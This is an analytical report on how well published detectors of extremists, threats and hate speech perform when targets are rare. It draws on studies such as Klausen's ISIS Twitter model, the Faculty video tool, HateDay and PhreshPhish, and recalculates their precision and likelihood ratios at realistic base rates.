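Clemmow and her colleagues at University College London tried to measure how common terrorists' warning signs are in the general population. They took the signs from a database, compiled from court records, news reports and similar sources, of 125 lone-actor terrorists who attacked or planned to attack in the United States, Europe or Australia between 1990 and 2015. They turned the signs into survey questions for 2,108 people aged 18 to 50 from a paid online panel.

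Such things are difficult to ask about, so the researchers tried two methods. They put the sensitive questions directly to 706 participants and questioned the rest indirectly. In the indirect method, one group saw five harmless statements, and another saw the same five plus a sensitive one. Participants reported only how many statements applied to them, so nobody had to admit to anything in particular. The difference between the two groups' averages should equal the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applied. For online contact with extremists, the difference was minus 40%, which is impossible for a share, so the researchers used the direct answers.

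Many of the supposed warning signs were common among ordinary participants. About a fifth had engaged with the propaganda of an extremist group, 12.8% had expressed a desire to hurt others, and 3.3% had access to a stockpile of weapons. They reported an average of 5.3 recent stresses, while the attackers' records showed an average of 3.2. The attackers more often had criminal convictions, a diagnosed mental disorder, a history of substance abuse and ties to other extremists. No single factor easily separated the two groups.

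These frequencies limit the likelihood ratio of any one sign. Even if every attacker had expressed a desire to hurt others, the ratio could be no higher than 1 divided by 0.128, or about 8. The limit is about 5 for propaganda and about 30 for weapons. If every attacker showed all three signs, and the signs occurred independently of one another in the general population, together they would multiply the odds by about 1,200. That would raise Sageman's 3 in 100 million to about 1 in 28,000. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the signs probably cluster in the same people and many attackers lack at least one of them.

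The comparison has important weaknesses. The panel was not a representative sample, and participants may have understood "extremist" loosely. The attackers' data came from documents written by others, such as journalists, who had little reason to record minor events like a friend breaking a promise. Some of the extra stress among ordinary people probably appears only because they were asked about it. The paper's claim that combinations of factors matter more than any single factor is plausible, but a survey that included only one member of an extremist group cannot test combinations rare enough to be useful.

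### Violent and non-violent users of Stormfront

Most people in Clemmow's survey were not extremists. It is harder to distinguish violent extremists from non-violent ones who share their beliefs. Ryan Scrivens, a criminologist at Michigan State University, and his colleagues have spent more than five years comparing the two groups' posts on Stormfront, the oldest and largest white supremacist forum. He summarised the project in *Understanding Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremist Activity Online* (2026), a three-part series published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET).

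The core sample is 99 users, some of whom had committed violence offline. For GNET's *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (2022), Scrivens analysed 3,000 posts by violent users, by non-violent users and by a comparison group from the same part of the forum. He coded them for ideology, for personal grievances and for "mobilisation", which covers things like recruiting, urging others to act and encouraging violence. A further analysis, which GNET (2024) summarised, separated the forum's busiest days from the rest. The main counts were:

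| What the posts contained | Violent users | Non-violent users | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist ideology | 748 | 1,328 | 857 |
| Mobilisation, all kinds | 157 | 277 | 189 |
| – radicalising others or pushing them to act | 46 | 150 | 91 |
| – encouraging violence | 10 | 28 | 14 |
| – extremist slogans, symbols or heroes | 61 | 21 | 26 |
| Mobilisation on the busiest days (2024 analysis) | 147 | 92 | 46 |
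| Mobilisation on other days (2024 analysis) | 79 | 140 | 105 |

In the first analysis, the non-violent users posted more of almost everything that a threat detector would look for. A system that ranked users by how alarming their posts were would tend to put the non-violent ones at the top. Scrivens suggests that non-violent users see themselves as the movement's ideologues, while violent ones keep a low profile because they fear the police and anti-racist groups. The violent users' posts stood out mainly for slogans and symbols, which appeared about three times as often as in non-violent users' posts.

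That pattern may not be stable. On the forum's busiest days, violent users posted more mobilisation messages than non-violent users, the reverse of other days. Scrivens and Chermak suggest that the violent users were taking advantage of a larger audience. They also report that violent users who joined early in the forum's life posted less than those who joined later, while the opposite was true of non-violent users. A detector trained on an average over all these conditions could be wrong in any one of them.

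Scrivens and Chermak conclude that analysts should worry less about prolific posters and more about those who post little. The data give some support to the first part of this advice, but the second part is much weaker as a way to find attackers, because on most forums a small group writes most of the posts and nearly everyone else posts little. The November series cites several studies that found such a group of "super-posters". A search for quiet users would therefore flag most of the forum.

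The evidence is also thin. It comes from one forum, and much of the movement has since moved to Telegram, Discord and gaming platforms. The data do not record when each user committed violence, so nobody can tell whether the posts came before or after it. If violent users became cautious because of what they had done, their silence resulted from the violence and would not have helped predict it. Other comparisons are even smaller. Scrivens and Chermak mention one that covered 26 users and another that covered nine manifestos.

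### Attackers and their friends on Facebook

Wolfowicz and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem did take the timing of the violence into account. They started with 150 people who had carried out attacks in Israel between 2014 and 2018 and found Facebook profiles for 60 of them, of which 48 were fully public. They matched each of these 48 Palestinian attackers with two other men of the same age from the same town, usually the attacker's Facebook friends, who had posted radical content at least once. They then compared what everyone had posted in the 100 days before the attack.

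This is a demanding test, because the 96 non-targets are exactly the kind of people whom a text detector would confuse with attackers. The researchers deliberately looked beyond the text, at behaviour such as sharing and reactions from friends. They found several differences:

- 54% of attackers had posted about an earlier attack by one of their Facebook friends, against 22% of the others.
- Shared content made up 33% of the attackers' posts on average, against 15%.
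- Posts that they had written themselves made up 18%, against 31%.
- Other users passed on the attackers' posts about three times as often.

The share of posts with radical content differed less, at 70% against 58%, a marginally significant difference. As on Stormfront, the violent men wrote less, which limits what text analysis alone can reveal about them.

A statistical model that combined these measures had an AUC of 0.86 and classified 78% of the men correctly, compared with 67% if all of them had been labeled non-attackers. The model caught 28 of the 48 attackers (58% recall) and wrongly flagged 11 of the 96 other men (an 11.5% false positive rate). It was therefore about 5 times as likely to flag an attacker as a non-attacker, a likelihood ratio of 5. With a stricter threshold, it wrongly flagged only two men, and its reported accuracy implies that it caught 18 attackers. This raised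 the likelihood ratio to 18, and 18 of the 20 flags were correct.

That 90% precision depends on the sample, in which one man in three was an attacker. If 1% of radicals were future attackers, a higher share than the researchers assume, a pool of 10,000 would include 100. The stricter model would catch about 38 of them and wrongly flag about 206 other people, so about 15% of its flags would be right. The looser model would catch 58 and wrongly flag more than 1,100, so about 5% of its flags would be right.

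Even these figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers tested it on the same 144 men it was trained on. The ratio of 18 is also based on only two false positives, and a third would have lowered it to 12. Wolfowicz and colleagues recommend such software only for sorting a list of known radicals that analysts have already chosen by hand, which is much easier to defend than scanning everyone. They also expect it to do better in countries where radical attitudes are less common, but that does not follow. Precision depends on the proportion of attackers among the radicals screened, and a country with fewer radicals may have correspondingly fewer attackers.

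### When an error in the base rate matters

Suppose that the best available base rate could be ten times too high or ten times too low, which is not a pessimistic assumption given the omissions in Sageman's count. An error in the base rate changes the odds after a flag by nearly the same factor. An error in the likelihood ratio does so too, and small studies like the one on Facebook leave a good deal of room for that. The effect on precision depends on where the calculation starts:

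| Screening | Likelihood ratio | Base rate ten times lower | Best estimate | Base rate ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people, 3 of them plotters | 1,000 | 1 flag in 333,000 right | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Known radicals, 1% of them future attackers | 18 | 1.8% right | 15% | 67% |

The uncertainty makes no practical difference to screening the whole population. Even if there were nine undetected plotters for each one Sageman counted, more than 99.9% of the flags would be wrong. The base rate would have to be over 30,000 times higher for half the flags to be correct.

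For a list of known radicals, the same tenfold error determines whether a flag is nearly worthless or more likely right than wrong. The base rate is also least certain for this group. The 1% in the table is a generous reading of a limit on how many radicals will *ever* act, whereas the Facebook study covered only the 100 days before an attack. If 1% of the people on a list were going to attack within the next ten years, at an even rate, about 0.03% would do so in any given 100 days, and about one flag in 200 would be right.

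## What do published extremism detectors show, and on what data?

Developers rarely publish a detector's likelihood ratio, but readers can often calculate it from the other published figures. Its reliability depends on who labelled the targets and how closely the non-targets resembled them.

### Accounts that Twitter suspended

One of the largest tests dates from 2015, when supporters of the Islamic State (ISIS) were still numerous on Twitter. In *Finding Online Extremists in Social Networks*, Klausen, Marks and Zaman (2016) wanted to recognise extremists' accounts before those accounts had posted anything. They started from about 5,000 accounts that belonged to known ISIS members or had links to many of them, and added those accounts' friends and followers. They tracked 646,961 accounts from June to September 2015, and by the end Twitter had suspended 5.4% of them.

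The model used facts about each account, such as its age, its number of followers, whether it shared its location, and which of 2,376 ISIS-linked accounts it followed, but not what people wrote. The researchers trained and tuned it on 10,000 accounts and tested it on the other 636,961. At one threshold, it found about 60% of the suspended accounts and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. That is about 20,600 correct flags and 60,300 mistaken ones, a precision of about 25%, even though the researchers had already narrowed the population to people close to ISIS on the network.

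Klausen and colleagues drew five of the mistaken flags at random and looked at the accounts:

- One had too few tweets for them to tell what it was.
- One seemed to watch ISIS for research or surveillance.
- One was probably a bot, which tweeted verses of the Quran every few hours.
- One had never tweeted but followed three ISIS-related media accounts.
- One posted Arabic-language pornography.

The other flags examined that had been counted as mistakes included researchers, media accounts and some obvious ISIS supporters whom Twitter had not suspended. Flagging those supporters was correct, so the model's true precision may be somewhat higher than 25%.

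The pornography account suggests the opposite error, that some of the model's 20,600 "correct" flags may have had nothing to do with ISIS. The account followed none of the ISIS-linked accounts, and the model flagged it mainly because of its profile. Klausen and colleagues did not know why Twitter had suspended any particular account, and assumed that the reason was extremism. Twitter also suspends spammers, so a model that learns to predict suspension may learn to recognise spam as well.

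*Predicting online extremism, content adopters, and interaction reciprocity* (Ferrara, Wang and colleagues, 2016) used better labels. Volunteers who knew Arabic had listed and reported ISIS accounts, and Twitter's staff had checked the reports before suspending anyone. The researchers compared 25,538 of these accounts with 25,000 random users who followed ISIS accounts. Their best model used measures of activity, timing and network position, and had 89% recall and 86% precision.

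The two detectors are about equally good, although that figure looks far better than Klausen's 25%. Ferrara's model wrongly flagged about 15% of the ordinary users, which gives a likelihood ratio of just under 6, compared with 6 for Klausen's. If 5.4% of Ferrara's test accounts had been targets, as in Klausen's data, only about a quarter of the model's flags would have been correct.

In that test, the researchers mixed all six months of data. To imitate real use, they also trained the model on the earlier months and tested it on the later ones. Recall fell to between 65% and 73% when they trained on one, two or three months, but rose to 96% when they trained on four or five. A simpler model's recall dropped from 51% on the mixed data to 28% in the last of these tests. The results show that performance on mixed data is a poor guide to performance on next month's data, but they do not support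 a general rule that detectors get worse over time.

The model may also have learned partly to recognise the effects of suspension. Its most useful measure was the number of tweets. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that extremists are more active than average, but their sample contains about 130 tweets per ISIS account and nearly 1,200 per ordinary account, probably because Twitter had suspended the ISIS accounts. A live system would not have that clue, because it has to find accounts that Twitter has not yet suspended.

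The same researchers also tried to forecast what ordinary users would do, but did so less accurately. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.93 at best for detecting ISIS accounts, compared with 0.80 for predicting who would retweet ISIS content and 0.72 for predicting who would reply when an ISIS account contacted them.

### The same people in training and test

De Smedt and colleagues' detector of jihadist hate speech used the text of tweets. The 82% they report is an average of the results for hateful and safe tweets. Their raw counts show that the system flagged 84% of the hateful tweets and 19% of the safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.3.

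About 30% of the safe set was random tweets, which are easy to classify because almost any difference in vocabulary separates posts about cooking or sport from talk of crusaders and martyrdom. The tweets by journalists, imams and other Muslims were much harder to classify, but only 66 users wrote all 35,000 of them. De Smedt and colleagues describe splitting the tweets into training and test sets, but they don't mention keeping each user's tweets in the same set. The model could therefore have done well partly by learning the habits of 66 people whose tweets were in both sets.

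They also tested the system on new material. It flagged 76% of about 17,000 tweets from a different collection of pro-ISIS accounts. In another test, which mixed 50 jihadist manifestos with 450 Wikipedia articles, it flagged 40 of the manifestos and 60 of the articles. They report this as 86% accuracy, but 60 of the 100 flags were wrong, even though one document in ten was a manifesto. The system also classed 7% of *Alice in Wonderland* as jihadist hate speech.

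Balanced data also distort the paper's list of telltale words. In its collection, where half the tweets are hateful, 98% of tweets containing a variant of *kuffar* are hateful, as are 67% of those containing "kill". With a thousand safe tweets for every hateful one, about one in 500 tweets containing "kill" would be hateful. De Smedt and colleagues do warn that combinations of words rather than single words should raise suspicion.

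Repeated authors are a more serious problem in the QinetiQ study of 839 quotations. Lane and colleagues report 97% recall for terrorist quotations, which means the system missed about one of the 28. It correctly cleared 95% of the other 811 and wrongly flagged about 41. Roughly 27 of its 68 flags were therefore correct, a precision of 40%, on data where one quotation in 30 was a target.

The 28 quotations are not a random sample of terrorist statements. Even if they were, finding 27 of them would be consistent with a true recall anywhere from 82% to almost 100%. The proportions in the paper imply that five of the 48 people were terrorists and that these five supplied all but about one of the 28 quotations. The researchers split the data by quotation rather than by person, so when the system judged a statement by Osama bin Laden, one of the five, it had very probably trained on others of his.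 The words most typical of the terrorist class referred to the "twin towers" and other targets of attacks. The 97% figure may therefore mean only that the system recognises what these five men talked about, and it is not evidence that the system would recognise statements by other terrorists.

The non-targets also lacked variety. They were British and European politicians, used to represent the general public, and some Islamic campaigners against violence. The words most typical of the "centrist" class came from British politics. Politicians seldom post the rap lyrics, jokes about murdering a flatmate and war game commentary that are common among the public.

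Extremist quotations were harder than centrist ones to tell from terrorist quotations. A version of the system that sorted quotations into centrist, extremist and terrorist labelled 43% of the extremist ones as terrorist. Lane and colleagues write that a simpler version, which only separated terrorist quotations from the rest, solved this problem. Its 5% false positive rate does not establish that, because 681 of the 811 non-terrorist quotations were centrist. If all 41 false positives were among the 130 extremist quotations, the false positive rate for that group would be over 30%.

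Even a perfect classifier of statements would not reliably classify the people who made them. The raters judged only a quarter of the quotations from terrorists to be terrorist, and more than a fifth to be centrist.

### Propaganda made to a pattern

The best published figures for any extremism detector come from the UK Home Office's *New technology to help fight terrorist content online* (2018), which announced a tool that detects 94% of ISIS propaganda videos "with 99.995% accuracy". *Flagging extremist content online* (2018), a blog post by the developer, Faculty, explains that the second figure is the share of harmless videos the tool correctly clears, not accuracy in the usual sense. The false positive rate is therefore 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, and the likelihood ratio is 18,800, about a thousand times that of Lane's system.

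Faculty tested the tool on about 100,000 files that it had not used for training. If nearly all of them were harmless, the false positive rate is based on only about five wrongly flagged files, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 9,000. Any rate in that range would be excellent if the test files resembled what people upload.

Faculty expected 250 false positives a day on a site that receives five million uploads a day, few enough for one analyst to check. If users uploaded about 270 ISIS videos a day, half of the flags would be right. With fewer, most flags would be wrong, but the analyst's workload would still be manageable, so screening for something very rare can work in this case.

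The tool works because ISIS's media offices made videos in a recognisable style, with the same flags, chants and logos, so that viewers would know who made them. Software can learn such a pattern from examples, and a human can confirm a match by watching the video. According to Channel 4's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists*, the developers trained the tool on more than 1,000 ISIS videos, and one developer suggested that it may not cover homemade videos by individual supporters.

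A person's intention to commit violence is harder to detect than a propaganda video, because it need not appear in anything the person posts, and someone planning an attack has good reason to hide it. Nobody can check the label at the time, because whether the person was a future attacker becomes clear only later, if at all. The Home Office's 94% figure for videos therefore does not measure how well software can find attackers. Even for videos, the difficult cases include news reports that reuse ISIS footage, and how often the tool flags those matters more to journalists than its average over all uploads.

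### Large language models

Most of these systems are now outdated, because in the early 2020s researchers moved to models already trained on huge amounts of general text. In *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected posts that contained far-right or far-left keywords and labelled them by hand. The best versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, given only written instructions, outperformed BERT, an older and smaller model that the researchers had trained on labelled posts.

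A dataset collected by keyword usefully includes harmless posts that share the extremists' vocabulary. But it leaves out extremists who avoid those words, so recall measured on it can be too high. Dong and colleagues also warn about data from a period around an attack or a protest, since a model may learn what people were discussing at the time.

In 2025, researchers were still testing detectors on data in which threats were fairly common. In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) combined 915 threatening texts with 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 harmless ones. They call the last mixture extremely imbalanced, though about one text in 12 was a threat. They trained three language models on 90% of the texts and tested them on the rest.

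One of the models, Llama-2, reached 98% accuracy on one of the most imbalanced mixtures. The reported scores imply that the test contained 95 threats and 997 harmless texts, and that the model found 82 of the threats and wrongly flagged six harmless texts, a false positive rate of 0.6%. When it was trained and tested on a balanced mixture, it wrongly flagged four of 99 harmless texts, or 4%. Training on ten times as many harmless examples seems to have made the model less likely to flag harmless texts, and its likelihood ratio rose from about 22 to about 140. Both ratios depend on only a few false positives, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

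The more serious weakness is the choice of non-threatening texts. Most of the threats came from a collection of 22,175 hateful texts, only 606 of which were threats. Nguyen and colleagues left out the rest, such as insults and dehumanising remarks, and took all of their non-threats from texts that were not hateful. The results therefore do not show whether the models can tell threats from other abuse, which is most of what a moderator would need them to do.

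The weaker methods' scores depended heavily on which harmless texts the study used. The researchers repeated each test with the same threats but with harmless texts from a second source. With 10,000 harmless texts, this change raised the F1 score of a simple method based on word counts from 32% to 60%, and that of the language model Gemma from 57% to 83%. Llama-2, the strongest model, scored about 90% with both sources. All three language models in the study date from 2023 or early 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so today's best systems would probably make fewer mistakes on this test.

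Interpreting text better helps less in forecasting what someone will do. Lahnala, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying the Extremes*, tried to predict which Reddit users would join forums for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate and often express hatred of women. They used a language model to measure how closely each post resembled 89 statements from psychological questionnaires on subjects such as authoritarianism and violent intentions. They compared 82 users who became regular members with 100 randomly chosen Reddit users. The area under the ROC curve was just above 0.6 ten months before the first group joined and about 0.9 three to four months before.

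The forecast of incel membership had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 in a test where 45% of the users were targets. The National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph, which had the same area, caught 80% of spies but also failed 16% of loyal employees. If the forecast had the same trade-off and one Reddit user in 1,000 were about to join, about one flag in 200 would be right. Even a correct flag would identify someone about to join a forum, not necessarily someone who would become violent.

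The comparison group was also easy to tell apart from future members. The random users posted mostly about things like films, American football and losing weight. The study has no group of lonely, bitter users who never join, and those are the people such a system would confuse with future members. One mistake the researchers describe illustrates the problem. A woman wrote that if she ever got a job dealing with people, she would be especially kind to those who are "below-average" like her, and the model gave her post a high score for being cold and calculating.

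Other recent tests provide even less information about false positives. In *IYKYK*, researchers asked language models whether a given word belongs to an extremist group's coded vocabulary. They scored only the answer about that word, so wrongly flagging another word did not count as a mistake. *Evaluating AI capabilities in detecting conspiracy theories on YouTube* (2025) reports higher precision on a balanced test set than on the original one, in which 35% of the videos promoted conspiracy theories. Precision was higher because the balanced set had a smaller share of harmless videos that the models could flag by mistake.

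### The same detectors with rarer targets

The table shows precision, calculated with the formula, for each study that reports enough data. The last two columns show what precision would be with rarer targets if recall and the false positive rate stayed the same.

| Detector and target | Targets in the test | Recall | False positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
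|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klausen and colleagues: suspended accounts | 5.4% | 60% | 10% | 25% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Ferrara and colleagues: ISIS accounts | 51% | 89% | 15% | 86% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| De Smedt and colleagues: hateful tweets | 50% | 84% | 19% | 81% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Lane and colleagues: terrorist quotations | 3.3% | 97% | 5% | 40% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: threats (Llama-2) | 8.7% | 86% | 0.6% | 93% | 13% | 1.4% |
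| Faculty: official ISIS videos | Unknown | 94% | 0.005% | Unknown | 95% | 65% |

Test precision is almost useless for ranking these systems. Ferrara's system has more than twice the precision of Lane's in the test, but only about a third of Lane's precision when one case in 1,000 is a target. At that base rate, only the two lowest false positive rates in the table give a precision above 2%.

The assumption behind the last two columns probably overstates false positives for some systems and understates them for others. Klausen's non-targets were friends and followers of accounts linked to ISIS. Most people on Twitter had no such links, so the model might have wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of them. Lane's and Nguyen's systems would likely make more false positives on the public than in their tests, because the public writes many kinds of alarming but harmless text that neither test included.

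### How far to trust the labels

All of these rates measure agreement with a set of labels, and people disagree about extremism more than the results suggest. For *Beyond Dataset Creation* (Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2024), a specialist contractor graded posts in three languages by how radical they were and how strongly they called for action. Two trained linguists then regraded many of the English and French posts. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the English posts, kappa was 0.26 for how radical a post was and 0.13 for calls to action. For the French posts, it was 0.50 and 0.43.

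Such disagreement can change a detector's score as much as switching models can. Riabi and colleagues trained a model on the contractor's labels for calls to action in the French posts. It scored 66% when tested against the contractor's labels, but between 50% and 53% against labels that combined several annotators' judgements.

Using experts reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The specialist who closely read 30 texts for *Beyond the pale* could not classify four of them, because they dealt with local politics outside Europe and North America and lacked context. Lane and colleagues had three raters judge every quotation independently, which is more careful than many projects, but all three worked on the same team and may have shared assumptions.

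Wrong labels also limit how low a false positive rate a test can measure. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the posts that annotators marked as harmless is really extremist. A perfect detector would flag those posts, and researchers would count them as mistakes, giving it a measured false positive rate of 0.1%. Confirming a rate as low as Faculty's 1 in 20,000 requires labels on harmless material that are wrong less often than that. Trained viewers can label official ISIS videos that accurately, but annotators can't do the same for calls to action in English posts if they agree on them barely more often than by chance.

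## What happens when a detector is tested on an unfiltered sample?

The precision figures for rare targets in the last table hold only if a detector flags ordinary users no more often on a whole platform than it did in its developers' tests. Checking this requires people to label every item in a random sample of everything the system would see in use. The best such test concerns hate speech, which is a different target from violent extremism but shares much of its vocabulary. Hate speech is also far more common, so it should be easier to screen for.

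### A random day on Twitter

In September 2022 researchers collected every public tweet from a 24-hour period, about 375 million. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew 240,000 of them at random, excluding retweets. They took 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users write mainly in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States.

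Three annotators labeled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided the final label. Hateful tweets attacked, threatened or abused people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, a gender or a political camp. Offensive tweets contained insults or swearing but no such attack, and all other tweets were neutral. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

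The researchers then ran publicly available detectors on the random tweets, the labelled datasets that academics normally use, and HateCheck, a set of short test cases for known difficulties. To calculate average precision, they ranked all posts by score, noted at each hateful post what share of the posts up to that point were hateful, and averaged these shares. Across all the models and settings, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

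These average precision figures have different baselines, because a program that ranked posts at random would score roughly the share of hateful posts in the test. That share is 0.7% for the random tweets and much higher for a dataset built to contain hate speech. The detectors did about 13 times better than chance on the random tweets, but they were still not accurate enough to act on without a human check. No detector reached 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold in any language or country.

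### Results by language

The table shows the average precision of Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity. It beat the other detectors in every language except German, where one was slightly ahead. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Language | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40% | 97% | 38% ± 6 |
| Spanish | 51% | 96% | 34% ± 6 |
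| German | 54% | 96% | 19% ± 4 |
| Portuguese | 31% | 95% | 15% ± 7 |
| Indonesian | 66% | not covered | 11% ± 6 |
| Arabic | 19% | 90% | 10% ± 6 |
| English | over 50% | 95% | 10% ± 4 |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | 31% | not covered | 7% ± 4 |

The HateCheck scores are nearly the same for every language, even though Perspective does more than three times as well on French tweets as on English ones. A model from Facebook scored 98.7% on HateCheck's English cases, ahead of Perspective's 95.1%, but only 4.2% on random English tweets, where Perspective did better. Scores on the academic datasets can be just as misleading. An open-source Indonesian model scored 90% on those datasets and 3.5% on random tweets.

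Tonneau and colleagues found that better results went with a closer match between the groups attacked in the academic datasets and those attacked on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76). Political groups, for example, were the target of two-thirds of the hateful German tweets, but academics have seldom collected hate speech of that kind. The amount of labelled data available for each language did not explain the results, since English has the most and still did poorly.

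That correlation is based on only twelve settings, and average precision is a poor way to compare them. Perspective had an average precision of 43% on Indian tweets and 12% on American ones, but hate speech was more than three times as common in the Indian sample. So some of the gap would exist even if the detector distinguished hateful from harmless tweets equally well in both countries.

### Harmless posts that look hateful

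Many of the false positives were posts that were offensive but not hateful. Such posts were between 2.5 times (in French) and 19 times (in Portuguese) as common as hateful ones. Among the 50 tweets in each sample that the best detector scored highest, about a third were offensive but not hateful. In English, Arabic and Portuguese, and in the American and Kenyan samples, these tweets outnumbered hateful ones even at the top of the ranking. Swearing at a footballer involves many of the same words as swearing at an ethnic group, and is far more common.

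The neutral tweets with high scores were often about hate speech. In one, a user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others, such as a complaint about emigration rather than immigration, were a few letters away from a hateful statement. Many were replies that nobody could judge without seeing the conversation.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reports a cruder test that bears more directly on threats. The researchers searched the whole unfiltered day of 375 million tweets for nine phrases that call outright for killing Jews, Muslims or Black people, choosing wording that seemed impossible to misread. The search returned 90 tweets, and when the researchers read them, only five were violent hate speech. The other 85 (94%) were false positives, which presumably included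 quotations, condemnations and sarcasm.

### How much people would have to read

If a detector cannot be trusted to act alone, people have to read what it flags. Tonneau and colleagues worked out how much reading that would take. The number of flagged posts is the number of correct flags divided by precision, and the number of correct flags is recall times the number of hateful posts. Dividing by the total number of posts gives

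share of posts to read = recall × base rate / precision

To catch more than 80% of the hateful tweets, people would have to read at least 10% of all tweets. On that day, this would have meant reading 19,300 tweets for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. At 100 tweets an hour, the rate the 2026 study assumes, reading the English tweets once would take 51,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 6,400 people. In Turkish, reading 10% of the tweets would catch only 40% of the hateful ones. If people read 1% of all tweets, they would catch between 20% and 40% of the hateful ones in most languages and countries.

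Here is what those shares mean for 100,000 tweets at the average base rate, 700 of them hateful:

| Share read | Tweets read | Hateful tweets found | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 140–280 | 420–560 | 720–860 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 560 | 140 | 9,440 |

Reading ten times as many tweets turns up roughly two to four times as many hateful ones. The easy cases are at the top of the ranking, and each further one takes more reading to find than the last. The hateful tweets that ranked low were disproportionately ambiguous ones, on which the annotators had disagreed, and ones that attacked people over politics or gender.

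A platform that aims to stop people from seeing hate speech can save effort by checking popular tweets first. In the 2026 study, two-thirds of hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of all such reactions. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that moderators who gave priority to popular tweets could prevent 80% of the engagement with hate speech for 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue, whereas finding 80% of the hateful tweets themselves would cost 16.6%. This approach does not help anyone who is looking for future attackers, because a threat that nobody has liked may be as serious as a popular one.

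### Limits of the evidence, and newer models

HateDay covers only the text of public posts on one platform on one day. Because it was sampled at random, it contains few hateful tweets, from 31 in the Kenyan sample to 430 in the Indian one, so the confidence intervals are wide. The samples are also too small to test a detector of something much rarer. The 2026 study found that violent hate speech made up 0.025% of tweets, or one in 4,000, so a sample of 20,000 would contain about five.

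HateDay also tested public detectors, whereas platforms have private models and can see a user's history, contacts and conversations. The two large language models it tested, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, were small versions from 2024, and the researchers gave them a one-line instruction that did not define hate speech. They asked each model about each tweet three times and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. That allows only four different scores, so these models could hardly produce the fine ranking that high average precision depends on.

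The 2026 study enlarged the random samples to 30,000 tweets per language, added samples of popular tweets for a total of 540,000, and included GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025. It also narrowed the definition of hateful tweets to those banned by Twitter's rules, which did not cover attacks on political groups. Under that definition, only 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across the eight languages. GPT-5.1 caught most of them, but only at very low precision.

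This result probably understates what the model can do. The annotators counted direct attacks on a protected group and incitement to violence against it. GPT-5.1's prompt also told it to flag "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, so some of its false positives may have been posts that fit the prompt. The researchers did not adjust the prompt or the model, and stronger models have appeared since. Tests on built datasets give little indication of how much adjustments or a stronger model would help. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b reached 93.2% accuracy on posts from Stormfront, but a simple method based on word counts reached 89.7%.

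As with extremism, disagreement among annotators limits how well any model can score. In HateDay, all three annotators chose the same class for 93.4% of tweets, but most tweets are plainly harmless and easy to agree on. In the enlarged sample, kappa was only 0.50. The 2026 study also grouped 423 hateful tweets by how many annotators had called them hateful, and all three had done so for only 103.

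### Rarity and unfamiliar material

A detector could look worse on a random sample for two reasons. First, targets are rarer than in the test set, which lowers precision without changing recall or the false positive rate. Second, the detector may be worse at telling targets from non-targets because the sample contains kinds of posts that the test set lacked. This raises the false positive rate, lowers recall, or both. Better training data can help with unfamiliar posts, but it doesn't change how rare targets are.

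In the 10% row of the table above, which uses HateDay's figures, the detector finds 80% of the hateful tweets and flags 9,440 of 99,300 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 9.5%. With those same two rates, its precision would be 89% on a balanced test set, but it is only 5.6% on the random tweets because so few of them are hateful.

Unfamiliar material clearly played a part too, as the undercounted political hate suggests. The size of its effect is unknown because the study does not give recall and false positive rates for the academic datasets. A random sample can also be easier in some respects. Most random tweets are about everyday topics and are easy to clear, whereas academics often collect posts by searching for abusive words, which brings in more difficult cases. A random sample has a lower proportion of difficult posts but a greater variety of them.

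*PhreshPhish*, the study of fraudulent websites, isolated the effect of rarity by changing only the base rate. Its developers collected phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, and harmless pages, many of them from the browsing records of more than six million people. They kept the harmless pages the same and varied the number of phishing pages, from 0.05% to 24% of the test. Tests at the lowest rates contained few phishing pages, so the developers averaged the results over many samples, including 586 at 0.05%.

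The table gives the precision of three models when each caught 90% of the phishing pages. They are a simple statistical model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro given only instructions, and a smaller language model that the developers trained on their own data.

| Base rate | Simple model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| 5% | 60% | 79% | 86% |
| 1% | 22% | 41% | 54% |
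| 0.5% | 12% | 26% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 16% |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 3.9% | 8.9% |

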